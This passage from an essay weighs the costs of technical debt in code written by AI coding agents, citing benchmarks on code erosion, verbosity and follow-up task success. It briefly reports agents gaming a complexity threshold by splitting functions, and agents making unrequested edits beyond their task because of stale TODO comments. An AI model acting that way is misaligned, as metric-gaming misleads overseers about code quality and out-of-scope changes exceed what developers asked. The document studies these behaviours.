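Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The decline starts at 75-fold a year when models first reach that score and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, and they warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

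*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, including on software engineering benchmarks. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks*, an analysis on LessWrong, found a faster fall on one coding benchmark, where the cost of a given score halved every 1.0 to 2.4 months, a fall of at least 30-fold a year.

Waiting makes sense while the price of the refactoring falls by more than the interest paid in the meantime. For the $2 refactoring, the savings from waiting are:

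| Annual fall in price | Saved by waiting one month | Saved by waiting two months |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $0.38 | $0.70 |
| 10-fold | $0.35 | $0.64 |
| 5-fold | $0.25 | $0.47 |

Each change made before the refactoring costs an extra $0.50. If the shop changes this code every month, it should refactor now, because even a 13-fold fall in prices saves only $0.38. If it changes the code every two months, waiting saves money at the two faster rates of price decline but costs slightly more at the slowest. Waiting is therefore a poor choice for code that changes often, even when prices are falling fast.

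This assumes that the interest stays at $0.50. If the interest is entirely an agent's extra work, it gets cheaper too. With one change a month for ten months, starting a month from now, and model prices falling 13-fold a year, the total interest is about $1.85 instead of $5. That is less than the $2 refactoring, so the shop should leave the duplicate alone. But if the interest includes a person's time or refunds to customers who got the wrong quote, cheaper models won't reduce that part.

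The code may also not survive long enough for anyone to repay the debt. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026), in *Strategic Technical Debt*, compare a shortcut in an early product to a financial option, because the team has to repay the debt only if the product succeeds. Leaving out the discount for time, their rule favours the shortcut when:

saving now > *p* × repayment cost + (1 − *p*) × lost salvage

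*p* is the probability that the product succeeds, and lost salvage is how much more a proper version would be worth for reuse if the product fails. Suppose a proper version costs $10, a shortcut costs $6 and repaying the debt later costs $8. If *p* is 0.3 and nothing is reusable, the shortcut saves $4 now and has an expected later cost of $2.40. If the proper version would leave parts worth an extra $3 in the team's next product, the shortcut's expected later cost rises to $4.50, so the proper version is cheaper.

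Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari's paper is purely theoretical, with no data on real projects. In its model, if the debt carries no interest, the team should wait to repay it until it commits to the product. With interest, the team should repay early only if the interest rate exceeds a discount that reflects both time and the chance of failure. The argument doesn't cover shortcuts that can do damage even if the product fails, such as a security hole or a database without backups. The paper also notes that when code is cheap to write, so is the proper version, which weakens the case for taking on debt.

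Willison, in *AI should help us produce better code*, draws the opposite conclusion from low prices. He thinks clean-ups now cost so little that teams needn't tolerate even minor flaws. Many clean-ups are simple but time-consuming, such as renaming a concept throughout a project or merging two slightly different features. Willison runs these jobs in the background, checks the resulting pull request and throws it away if it's bad.

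His argument depends on repayment getting cheaper faster than interest does. If the shop's refactoring falls from $2 to $0.20 while the interest stays at $0.50 per change, one later change justifies it. If the interest also falls, to $0.05, the break-even point is still four changes. Somebody also has to check the pull request, and the cost of their time isn't falling 13-fold a year.

Delay can make the repair larger. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari call debt "contagious" when other parts of the program come to depend on the shortcut, so removing it means changing them too. Repair work would have to grow by about 24% a month to cancel out a 13-fold annual fall in price. That is fast for one duplicated discount rule but may be possible for a bad data format that every new feature uses.

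A better agent might also choose a better refactoring, which is a reason to wait when the right design is unclear. But it will have less information to work with if nobody wrote down why the shortcut was there.

Waiting can fail even when the person who decides is also responsible for the result. The University of California, Berkeley, put off a $1 million upgrade to its email system because it planned to replace the system within 12 months. In November 2011, two disks failed during a period of heavy use, and the system went down. Allman thinks the delay was a reasonable risk that turned out badly, and he credits the official who chose it for accepting responsibility.

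With an agent, it is often unclear who has made such a bet. The employee who decides to wait gets the finished feature today and may no longer be on the project when the repair becomes cheap. Waiting saves effort only if someone later remembers the shortcut and fixes it, and the comment studies suggest that the reminder may disappear before that happens.

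## What happens to code that agents keep extending

The risk of leaving design debt for later depends partly on how fast it builds up. Most coding benchmarks can't measure this because they give an agent one task in code that people wrote, grade the result and throw it away, so the agent never has to build on its own earlier decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend their own programs for up to eight steps in a row.

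### Extending one program step by step

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, which the researchers wrote by hand and divided into 196 steps, called checkpoints. At each problem's first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it gets a new specification and its code from the previous checkpoint, but not the earlier conversation. An owner who opens a new session for every feature puts the agent in much the same position.

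The specifications describe only what the program does from the outside, such as its command-line options and the format of its output. The agent decides which functions and files to create. Tests that the agent can't see then check the new behaviour and everything from earlier checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models this way, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

One of the problems is a tool for searching code, which grows over five checkpoints:

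1. Search Python files for exact text or a regular expression (a pattern that matches text).
2. Add JavaScript and C++.
3. Match the structure of the code as well as its text, so that one pattern can find a function call whatever its argument is.
4. Add more kinds of rule and automatic fixes.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

A simple loop that opens every `.py` file and tries each rule is a good solution for the first checkpoint. At the second, the agent can either scatter special cases for JavaScript and C++ through that loop or put everything language-specific in one place. If it scatters them, it has to find and edit them all at the fifth checkpoint, which adds three more languages. The agent faces the same choice at the third checkpoint, for the code that handles different kinds of rule.

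An agent at the first checkpoint doesn't know that a later one will involve Rust, and preparing for it might be the kind of premature abstraction that Claude Code's old prompt warned against. But by the second or third checkpoint, the agent has a concrete reason to restructure, and Fowler would do so before adding the feature.

Orlanski's *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* describes what several agents did at the third checkpoint in an earlier version of the benchmark. GPT-5.2-Codex ended up with a search function of more than 140 lines, which built nearly the same record of a match in four places. Claude Opus 4.5 did better by putting the structural matching into its own class and adding one branch to the existing function.

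### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. The first, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already highly complex. They start by giving every function a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

The square root keeps long but simple functions from dominating the result. Suppose a small search tool has three functions:

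| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the options | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Load the files | 8 | 25 | 8 × 5 = 40 |
| Find the matches | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |

Only the last function is above the threshold, so erosion is 72 ÷ 128, or 0.56. If the agent adds a new feature inside that function, bringing it to complexity 18 and 64 lines, the function's mass doubles to 144 and erosion rises to 0.72.

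Now suppose the agent splits the patched function into three, with complexities of 6, 7 and 7. Erosion drops to 0, although the program still has all its decision points. If each new function does one clear job, the code has probably improved. But an agent could also game the threshold by cutting the old function at arbitrary lines and passing a dozen variables between the pieces, which would still bring erosion to 0 but might make the code harder to follow than before.

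The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns the researchers consider wasteful. Some of these judgements are matters of taste. Orlanski and colleagues count a variable used only once as a sign of verbosity, but the programmer who named one `offset` in Java's standard library presumably thought the name helped.

### How the programs changed

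None of the agents solved a whole problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This score includes the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one early bug can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only the new checkpoint's tests counted, and 66.8% on the core tests, which cover only what the specification states or shows explicitly. Much of the code was therefore usable but wrong in some details.

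Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions per program with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of each program's most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. A growing program will contain a larger number of complex functions, but growth alone wouldn't raise erosion, because erosion is a share of the total.

The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.7's version of a command-line tool called `forge`. Its `main` function started with 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and used Python's standard library to read the options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, which multiplied its mass by about 18. The agent had restructured the code and made it worse by replacing the library call with its own loop. Each of seven options had two branches in this loop, one for each way of typing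 it (`--role admin` and `--role=admin`), and the agent never wrote a shared helper for them.

Most of the growth in verbosity came from copying. Duplicated code rose by 96%, while the density of the other wasteful patterns barely changed. In a digital circuit simulator, Orlanski found a 65-line function for reading numbers that Claude Opus 4.5 had written at the third checkpoint. At the fourth, the program also had to accept an unknown value, written X, so the agent copied the function and changed a few lines. One function with an extra option would have saved more than 60 lines.

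The agent then wrote over 4,500 more lines without merging the two functions. But it didn't change either of them again, so within those eight checkpoints it never had to make the same edit twice. The duplicate therefore added almost no interest in Fowler's sense, apart from the extra text for later sessions to read.

Newer models did not always write better-structured code. Average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5, but rose slightly from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. The vendors' harnesses may explain part of the difference, because the Claude models ran in Claude Code, whose prompt at about that time included the rule against refactoring beyond the request.

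### Whether the decline was costly

The average cost of a checkpoint grew 2.2 times from the start of a problem to the end. Technical debt may not explain all of the increase, because later checkpoints also involve bigger programs, which take longer to read whatever their structure.

Orlanski and colleagues checked how well each measure predicted what happened at the next checkpoint. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

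| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Complexity of the worst function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicted whether the agent would pass the next tests, and only weakly predicted what the attempt would cost. Program length predicted both much better. Changing the threshold from 10 to 8 or 12 made little difference. These correlations can't rule out an effect of structure, because problems differ in many other ways, but they are no reason to treat a rise in erosion as a measured harm.

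### Comparison with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues tested whether human programmers' code declines in the same way by measuring a sample of up to 30 commits from each of 473 open-source Python projects.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Rise in verbosity per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
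| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

Popularity made little difference. Projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub averaged 0.33 for erosion, and those with at least 10,000 averaged 0.37.

The gap in average levels is large, but the agents and the human developers worked under different conditions. The agents were writing new programs from scratch and adding a substantial feature at every checkpoint, whereas a sampled human commit might change a single line. The human projects are also ones that people have kept maintaining. Nobody gave the 36 problems to human developers, so the figures don't show how much human-written programs would have eroded under the same specifications and time limits.

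A high score also doesn't always mean that a project is in trouble. Hugging Face's `transformers`, one of the most widely used machine-learning libraries, has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average. It has a separate implementation for each family of models, and these repeat a lot of code.

### Whether asking for good structure is enough

The agents in these runs had little encouragement to refactor. Their instructions were to implement the specification fully, followed by the sentence "That is all you need to do." Orlanski and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts on three models.

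The "anti-slop" prompt lists things to avoid, such as huge functions, heavy nesting and unnecessary checks. From the second checkpoint on, it also tells the agent to focus only on adding the new features. The "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it's correct and then "refactor to ensure the code is high quality." Any refactoring under this prompt is requested, so the experiment tests how well a standing instruction works.

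| Model | Prompt | All tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Basic | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Basic | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | Basic | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
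| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts lowered erosion and verbosity for all three models. The anti-slop prompt, which listed bad habits and told the agent to stick to the new features, lowered average erosion by between 34% and 57%. The prompt that explicitly asked for refactoring helped less. The prompts differ in too many ways to say why, but avoiding a mess may be easier for an agent than finding and fixing one later.

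The improvement was there from the first checkpoint. After that, the code mostly kept getting worse at a similar rate, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, which ended with better code than it started with.

Starting with cleaner code still helps. The anti-slop prompt cut erosion by 0.28 for GPT 5.5, and agents overall added about 0.026 per checkpoint. At that rate, it would take more than ten checkpoints to undo the reduction, and the longest problems have only eight. The instruction could therefore keep a small program's erosion below the usual level for as long as agents work on it. A program that agents extend hundreds of times would presumably lose the advantage, unless something else slowed the erosion.

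Costs rose by 12.1% on average, and the strict score fell in five of the six comparisons. The biggest drops were for GPT 5.5, which passed 29 checkpoints with the basic prompt, 18 with anti-slop and 16 with plan-first. These numbers come from a single run of each combination, and one early bug can cause several checkpoints to fail, so some of the drop may be chance. Plan-first slightly raised the core score for every model, which suggests that the agents could still build the main features. They may have broken small details while tidying, but the published scores don't show whether this happened.

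Other experiments also suggest that asking for better structure has limited effects. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), agents were repeatedly asked to refactor. Recognised structural refactorings, such as moving or extracting code, made up only 7.2% to 20.6% of the changes, depending on the model. Most of the rest were ordinary edits, and agents sometimes removed code they had added in an earlier turn.

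In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, Sagenschneider (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 make 60 successive changes to a web service, each in a fresh session, and repeated the sequence ten times per condition. One version used Spring, a common Java framework in which the agent adds each rule to an existing method. The other used OfficeFloor, Sagenschneider's own framework, in which each rule becomes a new function.

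A plain request for well-structured code didn't reduce total complexity. In the Spring version, the total ended at 694 with that request, compared with 652 when the agent got only the change request. Instructions affected where the complexity sat in the Spring version but barely moved it in the OfficeFloor version. The codebase with more concentrated complexity did better on cost, time and a measure of comprehension, the opposite of what one would expect from the erosion measure. The comparison covered one small service and one model, and Sagenschneider has a stake in it, but the result is another reason not to assume that spreading complexity out makes the next change cheaper.

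### Newer models and the threshold

As of October 2026, the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, had no results for models newer than GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) ran four later models on 35 of the benchmark's problems: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash.

After every turn in which an agent changed code, the harness sent it a message. In one condition, the message only repeated general instructions about code quality. In another, it also listed each changed function with a complexity above 6, with a request to bring each one under that limit.

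The general reminder alone lowered erosion for all four models. It removed most of the erosion for Claude Haiku 5.5, leaving 0.046, but the other three still had 0.43 to 0.70, so the problem persisted in newer models. Naming the functions brought erosion close to zero in every case.

Splitting a function can easily satisfy the threshold, so this apparently complete fix may overstate the improvement. Chapados and colleagues tested for this by merging functions called from only one place back into the code that called them. For the three models other than Haiku, only 8% to 18% of the improvement survived, so most of the fall in erosion depended on where the agents had divided the code into functions. Some of the improvement was real, since total branching also fell by 14% to 21% and verbosity improved. Splitting a long function can also help a reader even if nothing else changes.

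The cleaner structure had no detectable effect on how many hidden tests any of the four models passed. Chapados and colleagues suspect that the programs are too small for good structure to help, and they describe pass rates on the benchmark as near saturation. Those rates are the share of tests passed at the last checkpoint, a far more lenient measure than the strict score, so they don't show that newer models fully solve most of the problems.

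### Repeated changes to real projects

Two other benchmarks start from established projects, so the agent extends a design made by humans. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of versions from Python projects, with the two versions in a pair on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. One agent reads the tests that the older version fails and writes up to five requirements, a second agent edits the code, and the two repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

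Their EvoScore rewards progress that lasts into later rounds. Each round's score is the share of the gap in passing tests that the agents have closed so far, and it is negative if the code is worse than at the start. EvoScore is the weighted average of these round scores, with round *i* weighted by γ to the power *i*. Suppose one pair of agents scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 over three rounds, and another scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With γ = 1, both average 0.5. With γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, so the second pair's average rises to 0.63 while the first pair's stays at 0.5. A late rise may reflect a design that was easy to extend, but the later requirements could also have been easier.

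Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had previously passed. Only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in more than half. On the tasks they solved, all 20 models tended to write smaller patches than the developers had, and their code scored worse on a maintainability index. Chen and colleagues conclude that the developers' extra lines gave the code a structure that would help with later work.

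They may be right, but the programming agent was instructed to make only necessary changes and "not expand the scope on your own or over-develop." The developers had no such rule, and their 71 commits probably included work that no test required. The result therefore doesn't distinguish the models' own tendencies from the effect of the prompt.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as *EvoClaw*, groups the commits of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality. It compares how an agent performs when it starts every milestone from the developers' code with how it performs when it builds each one on its own earlier code.

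The score combines the share of required new tests that pass with a measure of how far the agent's changes fix tests rather than break them. Models scored above 80% when they started from the developers' code, but the best result on their own code was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The agents kept adding features at a fairly steady pace throughout, but scores fell because the number of older features they had broken and not repaired kept growing.

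This is strong evidence that mistakes accumulate, but much weaker evidence about design debt. Deng and colleagues traced about 57% of Claude Opus 4.6's failure events to logic errors, in which the agent worked on the right part of the code but got it wrong. A later milestone then starts with an inherited test failure, a test for earlier work that already fails before the agent changes anything. Such failures would lower the score even if the code were well organised. *SWE-EVO* (2025) avoids them by starting each release-sized task from the developers' code, but this also means the agent never has to work with its own shortcuts.

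The agents' effort is also hard to reconcile with the idea that technical debt steadily makes code harder to extend. Through much of the first half of a sequence, they needed fewer turns on their own code than on the developers' code, with a median ratio of about 0.83. Unlike the agents in SlopCodeBench, they could carry what they had learned about the project from one milestone to the next. Effort rose only in the later stages, when they spent more of their time debugging. To measure how much of that extra work comes from poor structure, researchers would have to give agents tidy and untidy versions of a program that pass the same tests.

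## Whether agent-written debt hinders the next agent

An agent can make the next task harder in two ways. It can leave code that works but needs refactoring because it is hard to change, such as the shop's duplicated discount rule. It can also leave bugs that need fixing, so that a test for earlier work already fails when the next task starts.

### Tidy and untidy versions of the same program

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made a cleaner and a messier version of each of six repositories, changing only the structure, and used test suites to check that both versions behaved the same. For three repositories, agents made clean code messier, for example by copying logic and folding helper functions back into the code that called them. For the other three, agents cleaned up messy code. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes the code checker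 they used to measure cleanliness.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so tidiness made almost no difference to success. But the agent needed less effort on the cleaner code, using 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens, and returning 34% less often to files it had already edited.

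The savings came mostly from tasks involving several modules, where input tokens fell by 10.7%. On tasks centred on one very complex function or class, they rose by 1.8%. Two clean-ups show why the results differed. In the commons-bcel library, the messier version had two functions that were each several hundred lines long, and the cleaner version had them split into named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed and used 35% fewer input tokens. In a project called Genie, the clean-up added helpers around the main logic but left that logic unchanged. The agent had more functions to look through and used 8% more input tokens.

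In Fowler's terms, the interest on the messier code was about 7%. If a task costs $5, the interest is roughly $0.35. But the cleaner version of commons-bcel has 2,017 fewer flagged issues. If fixing each cost 10 cents (an invented figure), the clean-up would cost about $200 and pay for itself after nearly 600 such tasks. Cleaning only the code that agents often work in would pay off sooner.

The results behind these averages varied widely. Among ten identical runs, the one that used the most tokens typically used 2.5 times as many as the one that used the fewest. On 11 of the 27 tasks designed to involve messy code, the agent used more input tokens on the cleaner version. The tasks were also fairly easy for this agent, and harder ones might have shown an effect on success.

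### Agent code and human code

Agents' code may differ from people's in ways that a code checker doesn't measure. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* compares the two with a method called CodeThread, which turns one benchmark task into two. The researchers delete the code inside a few functions, keeping only the names and inputs, and an agent rewrites them from a written description. The agent's version must pass the project's existing tests but must not fix the benchmark's issue. The agent then tries to fix that issue twice, once with the developers' original functions and once with its own.

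The follow-up issue, the agent and the tests are the same both times, so a consistent difference should come from who wrote the functions. The table shows how the share of issues solved changed, in percentage points, when agents started from agent code instead of human code:

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
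| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points, and the same or better in the other four. The FeatBench comparison covers only 16 tasks, so Claude's 6.2-point gain there comes from a single task. The SWE-bench Multilingual percentages are consistent with a set of 32 tasks, in which case every gap on that benchmark would also come from a single task.

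The overall totals, calculated from the published percentages, are more informative. GPT-5 solved 187 of 406 tasks from either starting point. Claude and MiniMax each solved 25 fewer when starting from agent code, and GLM solved 39 fewer. The average loss across the four models was about 5.5 percentage points.

The loss averaged 8.2 points when the follow-up task was a refactoring, 6.3 when it was a new feature, and 4.1 when it was a bug fix. However, there were only 70 refactoring tasks, and GPT-5 solved two more of them when it started from agent code.

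The usual measures of code structure don't support poor organisation of the agents' code as an explanation for this pattern, even though refactoring depends heavily on the existing structure. The researchers examined 405 cases in which an agent solved the issue from only one of the two starting points, which was the human code 64.7% of the time. Differences in complexity and length between the two versions of the original functions did not predict which one would lead to a solution.

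A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. If it had, the odds that only the human code would lead to a solution were 1.83 times as high. Agents were also more likely to fail when starting from agent code if the patch they wrote for it was longer than the one they wrote for the human code, but patch length isn't a property of the code they inherited. Together, the predictors explained only a small part of the variation.

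In one Go project, the developers' function stored the time of the latest heartbeat, a regular signal that a process is still running. The agent's version returned without storing it. The existing tests didn't catch this bug, but after the follow-up task the program returned an empty heartbeat date and a new test failed. Reorganising the function wouldn't have fixed the bug, because the code to store the time was missing.

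Such bugs account for only part of the gap. The researchers had a model examine 262 cases in which only the human code led to a solution and the agent's functions differed from the developers' in more than style. It traced 54 of the failures (20.6%) to that difference. Most of the others remain unexplained, so some kind of poor structure that these measures don't capture could still contribute.

CodeThread also limits how much design debt an agent can create, because the developers had already chosen the functions and their inputs, and the written description listed implementation steps. But the method may make agent code look worse than it is. It excludes cases where the agent's functions had already fixed the follow-up issue, and in some of those the agent may have written better code than the developers.

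### Three changes in a row

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* leaves the design to the agent. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python repositories. An agent makes the three changes in order, each in a new session, building on its own earlier code. It also attempts each change from a version in which the developers made the earlier ones.

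The researchers first checked that the developers' patches kept passing the tests for earlier tasks, excluding tests of behaviour the developers later changed on purpose. If one of the remaining tests fails in an agent's sequence, the failure must be caused by the agent's code. They ran five harnesses with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts at a second or third task.

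Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of these tasks when building on their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of harness and model did worse, and the average gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. Under the stricter requirement that all earlier tests also pass, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6% when agents built on their own code.

One sequence comes from a project called python_unidiff, which reads text describing changes to files. The first task was to add a function that accepts this text as a string. The program expected to read from an open file, so the developers wrapped the string in an object that behaves like one. The agent, Claude Code with DeepSeek, split the string into lines instead:

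```python
StringIO(text)      # developers: each line keeps its ending
text.splitlines()   # agent: the line endings are lost
```

The agent's version failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let the program's main class accept strings as well. The agent used `StringIO` and passed when it started from the developers' code. When it started from its own code, it reused `splitlines()` and failed, leaving the program with the same bug in two places.

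This sort of inheritance was common. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own code already failed a test for earlier work before the new task began. The researchers compared those pairs with the rest:

| State of the agent's own code | Pairs | Change in new tasks solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass, from developers' code | The same, from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% | 1.9% |
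| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% | 56.6% |

When the inherited code passed every earlier test, agents did about as well with their own code as with the developers'. The difference on the stricter measure was +2.7 points (interval −0.5 to +6.1) after the researchers excluded 28 pairs in which the new task was already solved or they couldn't check whether it was. The researchers conclude that the debt agents leave for later agents lies mainly in failing tests rather than in code that is hard to change.

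The 1.9% figure overstates how much the inherited failures hindered agents, because an agent couldn't score without fixing an earlier failure that nobody had mentioned and that it couldn't see. The 7.6-point fall on the new task alone is better evidence that the failures made the work harder.

Many of the problems in the inherited code weren't shortcuts in the ordinary sense. In 28% of cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so the next session inherited unfinished work. In another 26%, the tests used a name or a set of inputs that the agent's code didn't have, and some of these mismatches may only mean that the agent made a different choice from the developers. But even when the inherited code ran and gave wrong results, the share of new tasks that agents solved was 4.4 percentage points lower. Running the earlier tests after every change could have caught those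 errors.

### How far passing tests clear the code

The comparison of passing code covers only a third of the pairs, and they were easier ones. When they started from the developers' code, agents met the stricter standard on 54.3% of these pairs, compared with 23.7% of the other pairs. The comparison is still fair, because both attempts in a pair face the same task, but the result applies only to the agents' better work. Where an agent struggled, its code might have been both wrong and badly organised, and this method can't separate the effects of the two.

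The researchers also used hidden tests to select this code, including tests they wrote themselves for 108 of the 300 tasks. An owner who relies on the project's own tests would probably let more mistakes through.

The 2.7-point gain also reflects both success on the new task and keeping the old tests passing. On the new task alone, the difference was −1.1 points (interval −3.8 to +1.6), so a small disadvantage is still possible.

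One of the paper's cases shows how working code can cause trouble later. In the project parse_crontab, the first task was to make the program run under Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers defined a replacement once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the calls that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. Later code from the project's history used `xrange` again. It worked with the developers' definition, but 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed in the agent's version.

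The agent had made the kind of local fix that creates design debt, and no earlier test could reveal that debt. The case is slightly unfair to the agent, since the developers presumably wrote the later code knowing that their own definition was there. Two-thirds of agents' starting code fails tests, and this case shows that the third that passes may still contain debt.

Such problems have little chance to build up over three small tasks. The median repository has 1,744 lines of Python, and the median developer patch changes 17 lines. If the agent's patches are about that size, only about 2% of a typical program has changed by the start of the third task. Of the 200 later tasks, 55 don't depend on the earlier changes. A wrong result can hinder the next agent immediately, but a confusing structure may do so only after many additions.

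The researchers looked for signs of design debt in the code that passed. They compared six properties of each earlier change, including its size and complexity, with the agent's result on the next task. None of these properties predicted when an agent would fail a task starting from its own code after succeeding from the developers' code, but there were only 36 such failures. Simpler changes were more often followed by success on tasks that the agent had failed when starting from the developers' code, so structure may have some effect.

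CodeThread seems to contradict the finding about passing code, because its agent-written functions also passed the existing tests, yet agents still did worse on the follow-up tasks. This may be partly because each CodeThread follow-up depends on the functions the agent wrote, while many SWE-Maintain tasks don't rely on the agent's earlier work. Gaps in the existing tests, such as the one that hid the heartbeat bug, may also contribute.

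These results are consistent with SlopCodeBench, where erosion grew but barely predicted whether the next step would succeed. A strong agent can read a long function and add another branch to it, so the code can look worse for some time before it causes a failure. Meanwhile, the agent may have to read more, as Trivedi and Schmitt found. But in SWE-Maintain, when agents succeeded from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens on their own code.

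### Refactoring code that is already unhealthy

Poor structure may matter more when the model is weaker or when the task is to repair the structure itself. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to refactor 5,000 Python programs from programming competitions, then ran each program's tests. They rated the original code with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 based on problems such as deep nesting and duplication. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, the company that developed the score.

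Five medium-sized models all broke healthy programs less often than unhealthy ones. The most reliable, a Qwen model, broke 19.3% of the healthy programs and 27.8% of the unhealthy ones. Gemma broke 44.3% and 59.4%. Bad structure can therefore make a program riskier to restructure, at least for these models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 13.2% of healthy programs and 16.0% of unhealthy ones. The same model in Claude Code broke 3.8% of healthy programs and 5.2% of unhealthy ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but Borg and colleagues used only 1,000 programs for these tests and could have missed a small effect.

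Claude Code was safer partly because it attempted less. It mostly renamed variables and tidied the layout, and the score didn't change in about 61% of the unhealthy programs that still worked afterward. Sonnet on its own improved the score and kept the tests passing in 69% of the unhealthy programs, compared with 25% for Claude Code. Both used the same model, so the difference must come from the setup, which included giving Claude Code whole folders of files to refactor at once.

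The programs were only 60 to 120 lines long, and people wrote them quickly to solve puzzles, so the results may not apply to ordinary software. The unhealthy programs may also have solved harder problems, which would make them easier to break regardless of their structure.

### Comments and instructions that are out of date

Agents also read outdated text. *Agent Distraction* (Saccone and Garikapati, 2026) studied this at Google by tracking "TODO" comments that link to a bug report. Programmers often fix or abandon the bug but leave the comment.

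Agents came across such comments in 13% of the sessions in which they read files. They ignored 94% of the comments and acted on the other 6%, and in 83% of those cases the developer hadn't asked about the bug. About two-fifths of these unrequested responses concerned bugs that were already closed. Over half concerned open bugs, and the agent edited code in 39% of those. One agent that was working on another bug changed a model downloader's code because of a "TODO", and stopped when the developer objected that this was outside the task. These figures are a rare field measurement of agents making unrequested changes, in this case prompted by comments written for people.

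After adjusting for the developer, the type of task and other factors, Saccone and Garikapati found that sessions with an unrequested detour used 77% more tokens and kept the developer waiting about twice as long. But only about 0.65% of sessions contain such a detour, if each exposed session counts as one encounter, so detours add roughly 0.5% to total token use.

An average that small would be hard to detect in an experiment. Trivedi and Schmitt removed "TODO" comments and similar markers from both the clean and messy versions of their repositories. In the two repositories where they could isolate the effect, the difference in token use between the versions hardly changed. Google has since used agents to find obsolete comments and propose deleting them. The agents have removed thousands of comments in six months, and human reviewers accepted more than 95% of the proposals.

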